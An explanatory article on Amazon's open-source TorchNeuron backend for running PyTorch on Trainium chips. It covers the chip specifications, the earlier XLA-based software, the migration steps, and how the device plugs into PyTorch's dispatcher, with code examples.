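# TorchNeuron: Amazon's open-source software for running PyTorch on Trainium chips

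## What Amazon released, and the chips and software involved

TorchNeuron is free, open-source software for running AI models on Trainium, the AI chips that Amazon designs and rents out through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It connects those chips to PyTorch, the framework most developers use to write their models. Amazon announced TorchNeuron on 19 October 2026 and published the code the next day, when the PyTorch Conference North America opened in San Jose, California. The release is a public beta under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use it before Amazon declares it finished. Amazon had begun a private beta in December 2025 (AWS, 2025).

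Schultz (2026) writes in Amazon's announcement, *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer*, that existing PyTorch code now runs on Trainium "with a single configuration change and no rewrite". As evidence, Schultz describes a demonstration in which Amazon engineers ran the same training script on a conventional chip and on Trainium, changing only the setting that names the chip. They found that the model "learned the same things at the same rate". This result concerns correctness, and Schultz gives no running times for the two chips, so the demonstration doesn't show which finished first or what each run cost.

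Colin Brace, vice president of software at Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, told Reuters that Amazon has more than 30 early customers (Nellis, 2026, *Amazon says its AI chips will work with popular coding language*). He said they work in fields including robotics, voice AI and world models, which predict how a scene or environment will unfold. Schultz names Cartesia, a voice AI company, and the Lieber Institute for Brain Development, which uses AI in drug discovery. Schultz says Cartesia ran its usual software for serving models after "minimal changes" to its PyTorch code. This is a good result, though the code still needed some changes and the headline says "no rewrite needed".

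Most of the press took the release as a move against Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Nellis described Amazon as "seeking to erode the advantage that underpins Nvidia's dominance", and noted that Google, which has its own chips, is also trying to attract developers with better PyTorch tools. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool*, gave the same account for the technology site GeekWire. Cheng (2026), in *Amazon open-sources TorchNeuron to bridge PyTorch, AWS Trainium*, put more emphasis on making new hardware easier to try. An updated version of the Reuters story, KSL's *Amazon says its AI chips will work with popular coding language* (2026), added that Amazon's shares rose 5% that morning. Morgan Stanley had named Amazon a "top pick" at about the same time, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of TorchNeuron.

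Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, told BNN Bloomberg (2026) in June, "We're not trying to replace Nvidia", and said AWS would keep offering both Nvidia's chips and its own for many years.

The reports also differ on how much code a developer has to change. Nellis writes that PyTorch code runs "without modification", while Woollacott (2026), in *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool*, writes that it runs "with minimal modification". AWS's technical documentation also uses the weaker wording, which is the one to rely on until the details are clear. Amazon has made similar promises before. When Trainium2 came out in December 2024, AIwire (2024) reported an assurance that customers could keep their existing code "with fewer code changes", and a year later AWS said that standard frameworks "run unchanged on Trainium". As of October 2026, any developer with an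 AWS account can now check such claims.

### From Python code to a chip

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training finds good values for the parameters. The computer runs the model on some examples, measures the error, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce it, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

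Programs store these numbers in tensors, which are grids with any number of dimensions. A list is a tensor with one dimension, and a table (a matrix) has two. An operator is a basic calculation on tensors, such as multiplying two matrices or adding two tensors entry by entry. Any model's recipe is a long sequence of operators.

Almost nobody writes that sequence from scratch. Developers use a framework, a library that supplies the operators, ready-made model parts and tools for training. PyTorch is the most popular one. Schultz says 85% of AI researchers and developers use it, without giving a source for the number, and Nellis says only that most AI developers do. PyTorch is a set of tools for programs usually written in Python, so Nellis is slightly wrong to call it a language. Meta's researchers created PyTorch, but a foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation has governed it since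 2022, although a reader of the Reuters report might think Meta controls it alone.

A product like TorchNeuron is possible because a developer's PyTorch code specifies which operators to run and in what order, but usually not how a chip should carry them out. That is determined by a backend, the software that performs a framework's operators on one kind of chip. PyTorch has one backend for ordinary processors and another for Nvidia's chips, and TorchNeuron is a backend for Trainium. In principle, then, a developer can move a model to a different chip by choosing a different backend, without changing the model code.

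A backend does its work through kernels, which are small programs that run on the chip and carry out one or more operators. They are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. Engineers write some kernels by hand, and compilers generate others. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular machine, and an AI compiler can also look for a more efficient way to run many operators together.

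A worked example shows where the savings come from, and also why AI needs special chips at all. Take two matrices of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each entry of their product needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, and there are nearly 17 million entries, so the whole product takes

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion arithmetic operations.

A large model computes many such products for every piece of text it processes or generates. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has at most a few hundred cores, designed to switch quickly between different kinds of tasks. But because the 17 million entries in the product do not depend on one another, a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute thousands of them at once.

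Adding the same two matrices takes only 17 million operations, about 8,000 times fewer than multiplying them. Yet the chip has to fetch just as many numbers from memory and write just as many back. The arithmetic units, which the multiplication keeps busy, therefore spend most of the addition waiting for data. This is why the speed of a chip's memory matters as much as its speed at arithmetic, and why merging operators in the compiler helps so much. If a single kernel does the addition straight after the multiplication, the chip doesn't have to write the intermediate result to memory and read it back.

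The usual chip for this work is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games, which also takes a vast number of small, independent calculations. Nvidia makes the GPUs most widely used in AI, and CUDA is its platform for programming them. CUDA includes a dialect of C++ for writing kernels, a compiler, and large libraries of kernels for matrix multiplication and many other operations, which Nvidia's engineers have tuned over many years. PyTorch's backend for Nvidia chips depends on those libraries. Nellis reports that Nvidia has worked for more than a decade on the software that makes PyTorch code run well on its chips. Any rival's software has to compete with the results of that work.

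### Trainium2 and Trainium3

Trainium is Amazon's alternative to the GPU. It handles both AI training and inference, but not graphics. Annapurna Labs, which designs the chips, began as an Israeli start-up that Amazon bought in 2015, according to TRT World's *Amazon bets on Texas and custom Trainium chips to challenge Nvidia* (2026). Each Trainium2 or Trainium3 chip contains eight NeuronCores, the compute units that software divides its work among. A NeuronCore has one engine for matrix multiplication and others for entry-by-entry arithmetic and for operations that fit neither category.

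AWS released Trainium2 in December 2024 and Trainium3 a year later. Jander (2025), in *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3*, remarked that the one-year gap matches the pace at which Nvidia brings out new chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Trainium3 on its 3-nanometre process, as All About Industries reported. AWS's published specifications give these figures:

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
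|---|---|---|
| Peak compute, 8-bit numbers | 1.3 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| Peak compute, 16-bit numbers | 0.67 petaflops | 0.67 petaflops |
| Memory per chip | 96 gigabytes | 144 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 2.9 terabytes a second | 4.9 terabytes a second |
| Most chips in one UltraServer | 64 | 144 |

A petaflop here is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. The number of bits is the space that each number takes up: 8-bit numbers are coarser than 16-bit ones, but they take half the memory, and chips can process them faster. Bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units. An UltraServer is a group of servers that Amazon wires together so tightly that software can treat their chips as one large machine. (AWS also rents Trainium2 in ordinary servers of 16 chips.)

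Trainium3 roughly doubles peak compute only for 8-bit arithmetic. Its peak compute at 16 bits, a format developers still use widely for training, is almost unchanged. A team that works entirely in 16 bits would benefit mainly from the newer chip's larger and faster memory.

For inference, memory is often the more important line of the table. A model of 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), fills 70 gigabytes, so it fits on a single chip of either generation. To produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) for one user, the chip has to read all the parameters of a conventional model from memory. Trainium3 reads memory at 4.9 terabytes a second, so this takes about 14 milliseconds and limits a single chip to around 70 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. On Trainium2 the limit is about 41. Operators partly get round this by serving many users at once, because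 a single reading of the parameters can then serve all of them.

A model with a trillion parameters would need 1,000 gigabytes at the same precision, so holding it would take at least seven Trainium3 chips or eleven Trainium2 chips. This is why the large UltraServers are needed. All of these are peak figures, and real programs fall short of them by an amount that depends heavily on the software. At full speed, a Trainium3 would take about 55 millionths of a second to carry out the 137 billion operations in the earlier example, but how close it gets to that depends on the kernel.

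After the TorchNeuron announcement, AWS unveiled Trainium3SR, a variant for faster inference, on 1 December 2026, according to Dotson's *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (2026). Two days later it gave new targets for Trainium4, which is due in the second half of 2027. AWS aims for ten times the compute, five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory of Trainium3, with up to 1,152 chips connected in one system. The targets a year earlier were six times the compute and four times the bandwidth, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

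### The Neuron SDK

TorchNeuron is one component of the Neuron SDK (software development kit), Amazon's collection of software for its AI chips, and cannot operate a Trainium chip by itself. Amazon shipped TorchNeuron in version 2.33.0 of the SDK on 19 October (AWS, 2026).

Several other parts of the kit stand between TorchNeuron and the hardware. The Neuron compiler turns operators into instructions for the chip. The Neuron runtime loads and runs the compiled program, and the driver connects the operating system to the device. Developers can write kernels by hand with the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), which has a library of finished kernels. Neuron Explorer records where a program uses time and memory, and Neuron Observer, also in public beta, monitors for failing hardware. The kit also has a separate component for JAX, a Google framework that competes with PyTorch.

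*Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026), the technical announcement on PyTorch's blog, lists two ways to run a model. Eager mode runs each operator as soon as the Python code reaches it, which suits research and debugging. The PyTorch function torch.compile compiles many operators together, and the announcement recommends it for production.

Developers install TorchNeuron as a package named torch-neuronx, which is likely to cause confusion because Amazon's previous PyTorch software for Trainium had the same name. Developers can tell the two apart by version number. The releases for PyTorch 2.13 and 2.14 are TorchNeuron, and the one for PyTorch 2.9 is the last release of the older software.

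### What "free" and "open source" cover

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone read TorchNeuron's code, change it, and use it in a commercial product without paying for it or having to publish their changes. A developer who hits a bug can look for the cause in the source code and fix it instead of waiting for Amazon.

TorchNeuron's licence does not cover all the software beneath it. The parts of the Neuron SDK have their own terms, and AWS has made them open source at different times. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, described a plan in which the compiler for whole models would become open source only in a second phase.

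The larger limit is the hardware. TorchNeuron is of little use without a Trainium chip, which customers can currently only rent from AWS. The software is free, but customers pay Amazon for each hour they use the chips. The limit should ease somewhat from late 2027, when Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips directly to customers, though it will still be the only supplier. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, confirmed the plan on an earnings call, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026).

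AWS's release notes list two families of rented servers as supported, Trn2 and Trn3, which contain Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips. The first Trainium and Inferentia2, an older Amazon chip for inference, are excluded, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026). Customers who still rent servers with those chips must move to newer ones to use TorchNeuron. The notes are older than Trainium3SR, so they do not cover it.

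Because TorchNeuron is in beta, a team that adopts it now can expect to revisit its setup every couple of months. AWS issued three versions of the Neuron SDK between early July and mid-October 2026, and with each it listed features it planned to remove and defaults it planned to change. It postponed one of these changes, to how the compiler treats 64-bit integers, from the October version to the next.

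TorchNeuron needs Python 3.12 or later. According to the Korean post, the stand-alone packages support only Ubuntu 26.04, and the torch-neuronx entry in Python's public package index is an empty placeholder, so developers have to point the installer at Amazon's own repository. AWS also supplies ready-made machine images, including some for the older Ubuntu 24.04, so developers can avoid most of these installation problems.

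## Amazon's earlier PyTorch software and why it was replaced

TorchNeuron is Amazon's third piece of software for running PyTorch on its own chips. The first two, torch-neuron (2019) and torch-neuronx (2022), needed a graph of the model before the chip could run it. A graph records the operators a program uses and which results feed into which later operators. Most PyTorch developers rarely have to think about graphs, because on a GPU they normally work in eager mode, which doesn't need one. This difference caused much of the difficulty with Amazon's earlier software.

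### Compiling a finished model ahead of time

AWS released torch-neuron in December 2019 together with Inferentia, its first AI chip, which was for inference only. A developer trained the model elsewhere, for instance on GPUs, and then passed it to a function called `torch.neuron.trace` with an example input. The function ran the model on the example and recorded every operator in a graph, a process called tracing. According to AWS, torch-neuron stored this graph in a format from TensorFlow, a Google framework that competes with PyTorch. Amazon's compiler then turned the graph into a NEFF (Neuron Executable File Format), the type of file that Amazon's AI chips run.

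Tracing suits a model that applies the same operators to every input, such as the image classifier ResNet or the language model BERT, both of which AWS supported. But a trace contains only the path that the example took, so if the model has an `if` statement that depends on the input's values, the trace omits the branch not taken. In addition, torch-neuron could not train models.

### Lazy execution in torch-neuronx

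AWS introduced torch-neuronx in October 2022 for two new chips, Inferentia2 and the first Trainium. It was a new product, despite its name's similarity to torch-neuron, and it could train models as well as run them. Amazon built it on PyTorch/XLA, an open-source project that connects PyTorch to XLA (Accelerated Linear Algebra), a compiler system from Google. *PyTorch + CUDA vs. XLA + TPU*, a blog post by the engineer jifengwu2k, gives a likely reason for the choice. JAX and PyTorch/XLA both used XLA already, so Amazon could support two frameworks with one compiler and one runtime. This is an outsider's guess, but it is consistent with the Neuron SDK's support for JAX.

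XLA compiles whole graphs, while PyTorch code issues one operator at a time. PyTorch/XLA gets around the mismatch with lazy execution, which works like this in a training loop:

1. Python runs the code as usual, but at each operator PyTorch/XLA only adds an entry to a graph. It returns a placeholder, a tensor that has a shape and a number format but no values yet.
2. The model's prediction, the calculation of the error and the adjustment of the parameters all go into the same graph. The chip has still done none of this work.
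3. The code calls `xm.mark_step()`, which marks the end of the step. PyTorch/XLA hands the graph to Amazon's compiler, which produces a NEFF.
4. The chip runs the whole file, and the placeholders receive their values.
5. On the next pass through the loop, Python records the graph again. If it matches an earlier one, PyTorch/XLA reuses the compiled file.

The compiler receives a complete training step and can merge operators across all of it, but developers have to mark where each step ends. Without the marker, the operators of the next step join the same graph. AWS's *Developer Guide for Training with PyTorch NeuronX* warns that a setting that delays the marker for several batches can make the graph so large that the chip runs out of memory.

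Here is a short training loop for an Nvidia GPU:

```python
import torch

device = "cuda"
model = Net().to(device)
optimizer = torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=0.01)

for x, y in data:
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = loss_fn(model(x.to(device)), y.to(device))
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    print(loss)
```

And here is the same loop for the XLA-based torch-neuronx:

```python
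import torch
import torch_xla.core.xla_model as xm          # ADDED

device = xm.xla_device()                       # CHANGED
model = Net().to(device)
optimizer = torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=0.01)

for x, y in data:
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = loss_fn(model(x.to(device)), y.to(device))
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    xm.add_step_closure(print, args=(loss,))   # CHANGED
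    xm.mark_step()                             # ADDED
```

With the earlier software, a CUDA user had to change two lines of code and add two. In Simpson's TorchNeuron example, only the device name changes, from `"cuda"` to `"neuron"`.

Those four lines are enough to train on a single NeuronCore. To train on several, the developer also had to load PyTorch/XLA's communication software, replace `optimizer.step()` with a version that combines results from all the cores, and put the data through a special loader. Saving the model required another function. AWS suggested wrapping the XLA lines in `if` statements so that the same script could still run on GPUs. This worked, but the developer then had two sets of instructions to maintain.

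According to AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron PyTorch Framework* (2026), PyTorch/XLA also replaced `xm.mark_step()` with `torch_xla.sync()`, and the old name produced a warning from PyTorch 2.8 onward. PyTorch/XLA had already removed the function that reports the number of workers taking part, so scripts that used it stopped with an error.

### Why printing a value or changing a shape was costly

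In the GPU version, `print(loss)` displays a number that the chip has already calculated or is about to finish calculating. Under lazy execution, PyTorch/XLA has only recorded the calculation, so it has to stop recording, compile the operations needed to obtain the loss, run them on the chip and copy the result back before Python can go on to the next line. Later steps can reuse the compiled file, but the program still has to stop and wait each time. An `if` statement that tests the loss has the same effect, and can also lead to a different graph for each branch.

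The replacement line in the example, `xm.add_step_closure`, postpones printing until the step has run. This works for logging a loss, but it is much less helpful for debugging, when a developer wants to look at a value halfway through the model and decide what to check next.

Changing tensor shapes also caused delays, because XLA compiles each graph for exact tensor sizes and has to compile a new one when an input has a new size. If a model trains on batches of text whose length varies from 1 to 512 tokens, XLA could have to compile 512 graphs, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes each. Padding every batch to 512 tokens with blanks reduces this to one graph, but a 100-token text then takes roughly five times as much arithmetic as it should. A common compromise is to allow only a few lengths, such as 128, 256 and 512. Even with a fixed batch size of 64, a set of 1,000 examples leaves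 a final batch of 40, which needs its own graph.

AWS says the XLA-based software supports "dynamic shapes", but the Korean forum post *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* lists them as unsupported in the old setup. Both could be right if AWS means only that a new shape works after the model is recompiled. The post also notes that, with TorchNeuron, models that use torch.compile still need to be recompiled for each new input shape.

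Hugging Face, which publishes widely used AI libraries, tried to shield developers from these complications with a library called Optimum Neuron. The library needed separate model classes and training tools for Amazon's chips, which Hugging Face had to maintain alongside its standard ones. Hugging Face now recommends that Trainium users go back to the standard libraries.

### What was missing

Lazy execution was not the only obstacle. Between December 2024 and June 2025, AWS's *PyTorch Neuron (torch-neuronx) release notes* (2025) gave the same three limitations for four releases in a row:

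- **torch.compile**, which has been part of PyTorch since 2023.
- **DDP and FSDP**, PyTorch's standard tools for training on many chips. DDP (Distributed Data Parallel) puts a full copy of the model on each chip, while FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel) splits the parameters between chips.
- **GSPMD**, XLA's own system for dividing a program among chips.

The second gap was probably the most serious for developers moving from Nvidia, since scripts that train large models on GPUs commonly use DDP or FSDP. AWS told developers to remove the DDP wrapper and convert the script back to a single-worker program before adapting it to several cores. For larger models, they had to learn Amazon's own library, NeuronX Distributed, which worked only on Amazon's chips.

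Chen and Patel (2026) say in the SemiAnalysis article *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that researchers had to relearn how to write a training loop, and that adding XLA markers throughout GPU code was "a massive turnoff". They also say that users had to rely on PyTorch/XLA's functions for splitting models across chips. This seems to conflict with AWS's notes, because those functions depend on GSPMD, which AWS said it did not support. NeuronX Distributed was the more realistic option on Trainium.

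Chen and Patel think Trainium was always better suited to inference than to research. A company that serves a model keeps the same design for a long time, so compiling it well is worth the effort. Researchers change the design constantly and use a much wider range of PyTorch's functions. The argument is convincing, and it explains why Amazon had large customers for its chips even though most PyTorch developers had little reason to try them.

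Amazon also depended on PyTorch/XLA for fixes. A bug in PyTorch/XLA slowed BERT training by about 10% between two versions of torch-neuronx. Until the next version came out, developers who wanted to fix this had to build their own corrected copy of PyTorch/XLA. Another bug was worse because splitting a table by columns could return the wrong data without giving an error. AWS listed this bug in December 2024 and still listed it, with a workaround, in September 2025.

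### The switch to TorchNeuron

AWS announced TorchNeuron in December 2025 at re:Invent, its annual conference, and included the private beta in version 2.27 of the Neuron SDK. In a notice dated 16 December, AWS (2025) said the change from PyTorch/XLA to TorchNeuron would begin with PyTorch 2.10.

AWS first announced the switch to TorchNeuron for Neuron 2.28, then moved it to Neuron 2.29, and then to Neuron 2.31 with PyTorch 2.12. But Neuron 2.31, released on 7 July 2026, still came with the XLA-based software for PyTorch 2.9. TorchNeuron became publicly available in October with Neuron 2.33, in versions for PyTorch 2.13 and 2.14.

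Amazon stopped supporting the old software for training while TorchNeuron was still in private beta. According to AWS's *Neuron no longer supports PyTorch/XLA for training starting with Neuron 2.30*, customers who wanted to train models were supposed to move to TorchNeuron and had to ask their AWS account manager for access. AWS advised those using NeuronX Distributed to stay on Neuron 2.28 until they were ready to move. For more than three months, then, the current SDK had no publicly available, supported way to train a PyTorch model on Trainium.

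Chen and Patel report that, for this work, AWS hired the lead of Google's effort to support PyTorch natively on TPUs, Google's AI chips. He had led TPU software, including XLA, from the start of Google's programme. Google has since released its own native backend, TorchTPU, so both companies have moved towards making their chips ordinary PyTorch devices.

### What happens to existing users

What customers can do now depends on which chip they rent:

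| Chip | PyTorch software | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Inferentia | torch-neuron | AWS's ready-made environments stop at Neuron 2.26.1; one older driver still gets security fixes |
| Inferentia2 and the first Trainium | XLA-based torch-neuronx, up to PyTorch 2.9 | Cannot move to TorchNeuron |
| Trainium2 and Trainium3 | TorchNeuron | XLA training support ended with Neuron 2.30; XLA inference support ends with 2.34 |

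Customers with the first Trainium are the worst off, because AWS has ended XLA training on their chip as well. To keep training with PyTorch, they have to stay on an old SDK or rent newer servers. Inferentia2 customers are slightly better off, because AWS's notice that XLA inference will end covers only Trainium2 and Trainium3. But they too are limited to PyTorch 2.9, and newer versions of PyTorch have since been released.

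For Trainium2 and Trainium3 users, much of the migration is deleting code. They change the device from `"xla"` to `"neuron"`, remove the markers and special loaders, and restore PyTorch's standard functions. Anyone who still has the original GPU script may find it easier to start from that. Code written around NeuronX Distributed will take more work because developers have to use PyTorch's own tools to recreate the way it divides a model. For inference, AWS says to replace tracing with `torch.compile`.

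Scripts written for XLA need changes when torch-neuronx is upgraded from 2.9 to 2.14, although the shared package name makes the upgrade look routine. Customers who must stay on the old software should pin the exact version in the install command. For Neuron 2.31, AWS gives `torch-neuronx==2.9.0.2.15.32035` and a matching compiler version.

AWS's documentation adds to the confusion. *What is TorchNeuron?* describes the XLA-based library as "versions before 2.14", which would include 2.13, but *Install PyTorch for Neuron* lists 2.13.3.0 as TorchNeuron, as do the release notes. *Install PyTorch via Deep Learning AMI*, the page for setting up a server with TorchNeuron, still ends with an example that uses `torch_neuronx.trace`, the old software's tracing function.

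## How a Trainium chip becomes a PyTorch device

PyTorch already has a mechanism for choosing between a CPU and an Nvidia GPU. TorchNeuron adds Trainium to that mechanism, so developers no longer need the markers and special loaders required by the XLA-based software.

### Device labels and the dispatcher

Every PyTorch tensor has a label naming the device that stores its data. The label is `cpu` for the host computer's processor, `cuda` for an Nvidia GPU and `neuron` for Trainium. When a program calls an operator, PyTorch's dispatcher reads the labels on the input tensors and looks up the operator in a table with a row for each operator and a column for each backend. For a matrix multiplication, the `cuda` column points to code that uses Nvidia's libraries, and the `neuron` column points to Amazon's code.

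The rows are the operators of ATen, PyTorch's core set. A new backend doesn't have to fill in every row, because PyTorch defines many ATen operators in terms of simpler ones. For example, `matmul` accepts tensors with any number of dimensions, but PyTorch reduces it to `mm` when both inputs are matrices.

An operator's result gets the same device label as its inputs and stays in that device's memory. Moving a model can therefore take little code, because once the parameters and input data are on the chip, everything the program calculates from them is there too.

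Tensors that the program creates from nothing are an exception. `torch.zeros(10)` makes a CPU tensor, and PyTorch normally stops with an error if an operator receives tensors from two devices. A developer can avoid the error by writing `torch.zeros(10, device=x.device)`, which puts the new tensor on the same device as `x`.

### PrivateUse1 and autoloading

The `cuda` column is built into PyTorch, as are the columns for Intel's GPUs (`xpu`) and Apple's (`mps`). *Pluggable PyTorch LLM Inference Architecture with vLLM and AWS Neuron Backends* (Biran, 2026) lists these two next to `neuron`. A chip company has to change PyTorch itself to get a built-in column. An easier route is PrivateUse1, an empty column that PyTorch's developers reserve for outside hardware. A separate package fills this column with its own operator code and names it, in Amazon's case "neuron". PyTorch accepts only one name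 for the column in each program, so a program can't use Trainium and another PrivateUse1 chip at once, though few people would want to.

A chip needs more than operators to work as a PyTorch device. IBM has used the same slot for Spyre, its inference chip for business servers. *Building Spyre as a Native PyTorch Device* (Rosenkranz, Trong, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the other parts IBM had to supply. These include an allocator, which reserves and frees memory on the chip; streams, which are queues of work that the chip completes in order; and events, which make one stream wait for a result from another.

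Spyre also shows that a GPU optimisation may do nothing on another chip, even if a shared interface lets the code run unchanged. PyTorch code can create several streams on Spyre, as it can on a GPU, but all calculations on a Spyre card wait in one queue. The card can move data while it calculates, but it can't run two separately submitted calculations at the same time. GPU code that uses streams for that purpose would still run on Spyre, but with no gain in speed.

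Amazon's package has to claim its column before a script first mentions `neuron`. PyTorch's autoloading feature takes care of this:

1. When a developer installs `torch-neuronx`, the installer records in Python's package data that it is a PyTorch backend.
2. When a script runs `import torch`, PyTorch searches those records and loads any backend it finds.
3. The package registers its operators under PrivateUse1, along with the name "neuron".
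4. The script can then use `neuron` like any other device.

AWS says autoloading works on machines with Neuron hardware. A script needs `import torch_neuronx` only if it calls Amazon's extra functions, such as the one that registers a hand-written kernel. If a faulty installation makes `import torch` fail, a developer can turn off autoloading by setting the environment variable `TORCH_DEVICE_BACKEND_AUTOLOAD` to 0.

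### One layer, forward and backward

A basic layer of a neural network multiplies its input `x` by a matrix of parameters `w`, adds a second set of parameters `b`, and replaces any negative results with zero. In PyTorch this is one line:

```python
y = torch.relu(x @ w + b)
```

If `x`, `w` and `b` are all on the `neuron` device, the line runs as follows:

1. Python evaluates `x @ w` first. PyTorch reduces it to `mm`, and the dispatcher calls Amazon's version. The backend compiles the operator for the chip, or reuses an earlier compiled copy, and places it in a queue. It returns a tensor with the label `neuron`.
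2. Python adds `b` to that tensor. The dispatcher sees the label `neuron` again and calls Amazon's version of `add`.
3. Python calls `relu` on the sum, and the dispatcher calls Amazon's version of that too.

In a small example, `x` is [1, 2], the rows of `w` are [3, 1] and [−1, −2], and `b` is [1, 1]. The multiplication gives [1, −3], the addition gives [2, −2], and `relu` gives [2, 0].

Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how much a small change in each parameter would change the error. These numbers are the gradients. A part of PyTorch called autograd produces them. During the forward pass it records each operator before the backend runs it, and keeps any tensors it will need later. When the script calls `loss.backward()`, autograd goes through its record in reverse and issues new operators:

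| Forward operator | What the backward pass does | Result if the incoming gradient is [1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| `relu` | Keeps the gradient where the output was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere | [1, 0] |
| `add` | Adds up the gradient over the batch to get the gradient of `b` | [1, 0] |
| `mm` | Multiplies `x`, turned on its side, by the gradient to get the gradient of `w` | rows [1, 0] and [2, 0] |

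Tensors in the backward pass are also labeled `neuron`, so the dispatcher sends their operations to Trainium too. Amazon could therefore use PyTorch's autograd unchanged, but had to supply the operators that appear only in the backward pass. If one of them is missing, inference can still work, and the gap shows up only when someone trains the model. AWS says it checks the forward and backward passes against PyTorch's ATen tests and publishes the results with each release.

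### How many lines have to change

Bishop describes the work of moving code to Trainium as "a basic configuration change". This is accurate for a script that names its device in one place, like the short GPU training loop shown earlier. Only its device line changes:

```python
device = "neuron"                              # was "cuda"
```

A PyTorch script moves its model to a Trainium chip with `.to('neuron')`. Most scripts also have to move each batch of data, as they would on a GPU, because data loaders normally produce CPU tensors. The example in *Introducing TorchNeuron*, the announcement by Bshara, Hundt, Diamant and colleagues on PyTorch's blog, leaves out this second step and marks moving the model as "the only change".

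Some scripts need no change at all. PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, introduced `torch.accelerator`, a set of functions that work on any supported chip. A script can ask for whichever accelerator the machine has:

```python
device = torch.accelerator.current_accelerator()
```

This gives `cuda` on a machine with an Nvidia GPU and `neuron` on one with Trainium. But much PyTorch code predates these functions and does not use them.

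A script that uses `torch.compile` has to select TorchNeuron's backend, even if the script is otherwise written entirely with `torch.accelerator`. By default, `torch.compile` uses the TorchInductor compiler, which TorchNeuron doesn't use. The developer can call `torch.compiler.set_default_backend("neuron")` once at the start of the script or add `backend="neuron"` to each `torch.compile` call.

The largest number of edits comes from code that calls `torch.cuda` directly. According to AWS's *Install PyTorch via manual installation*, developers install TorchNeuron with the CPU-only build of PyTorch, which has no CUDA support. Common calls then behave like this:

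| Code written for Nvidia | What that build of PyTorch does | Portable version |
|---|---|---|
| `model.to("cuda")` | Stops with an error | `model.to(device)` |
| `torch.cuda.synchronize()` | Stops with an error | `torch.accelerator.synchronize()` |
| `torch.autocast("cuda")` | Gives a warning and turns off mixed precision | `torch.autocast(device.type)` |
| `torch.cuda.manual_seed(0)` | Ignores the call | `torch.manual_seed(0)` |
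| `torch.cuda.is_available()` | Returns `False` | `torch.accelerator.is_available()` |

The errors are the least of the trouble, since they show the developer which line to fix. The last row is worse, because many scripts use that function to choose a device. Here is a fairly typical script for an Nvidia GPU:

```python
torch.cuda.manual_seed(0)
device = "cuda" if torch.cuda.is_available() else "cpu"
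model = torch.compile(Net().to(device))
optimizer = torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=0.01)

for x, y in data:
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    with torch.autocast("cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16):
        loss = loss_fn(model(x.to(device)), y.to(device))
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

On a Trainium server this script would probably run to the end without an error. It would find no Nvidia GPU, choose `cpu`, and train the whole model on the host's ordinary processor. The only hint would be a warning about `autocast`, and the customer would be paying for Trainium chips that did nothing. A version that works on both kinds of chip looks like this:

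```python
torch.manual_seed(0)                                          # CHANGED
device = torch.accelerator.current_accelerator()              # CHANGED
if device.type == "neuron":                                   # ADDED
    torch.compiler.set_default_backend("neuron")              # ADDED
model = torch.compile(Net().to(device))
optimizer = torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=0.01)

for x, y in data:
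    optimizer.zero_grad()
    with torch.autocast(device.type, dtype=torch.bfloat16):   # CHANGED
        loss = loss_fn(model(x.to(device)), y.to(device))
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

The script now has three changed lines and two new ones, about as many as the XLA-based software needed for a simple loop. With TorchNeuron, however, the training loop keeps its normal form, and only the two new lines are specific to Trainium. The three changed lines are ordinary PyTorch and would make the script more portable anyway.

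Amazon's promise of a single change therefore holds for tidy scripts, but many older ones need more edits. Most of these are easy, and a developer can find them by searching the code for "cuda". People who rely on a library may not need to make these edits if its maintainers already have. For instance, Hugging Face's Transformers library runs its own model code on Trainium as it does on other devices, according to *Does Your Model Run on AWS Trainium?* (Corvoysier, 2026).

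### When Trainium lacks an operator

PyTorch has a very large number of operators, and some cells in the `neuron` column are empty. In eager mode, TorchNeuron handles a missing operator by running it on the host's CPU and giving a warning. This is CPU fallback. The CPU works on data in its own memory, so each fallback takes several steps:

1. The program waits for the chip to finish calculating the operator's inputs.
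2. It copies the inputs from the chip's memory to the host's.
3. The CPU runs PyTorch's ordinary version of the operator.
4. The program copies the result back to the chip, where the next operator can use it.

A single rare, unsupported operator doesn't stop a model from working, so a developer can try the model first and deal with the missing support later.

The copying can be slow. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes up about 34 megabytes in a 16-bit format. If the connection between host and chip carries 50 gigabytes a second, a plausible speed for a modern server, copying the matrix to the host and back would take about 1.3 milliseconds. A Trainium chip at peak speed could do six multiplications of two matrices that size in the same time. If a model had 80 layers with one such fallback in each, the copying alone would add more than a tenth of a second to every forward pass.

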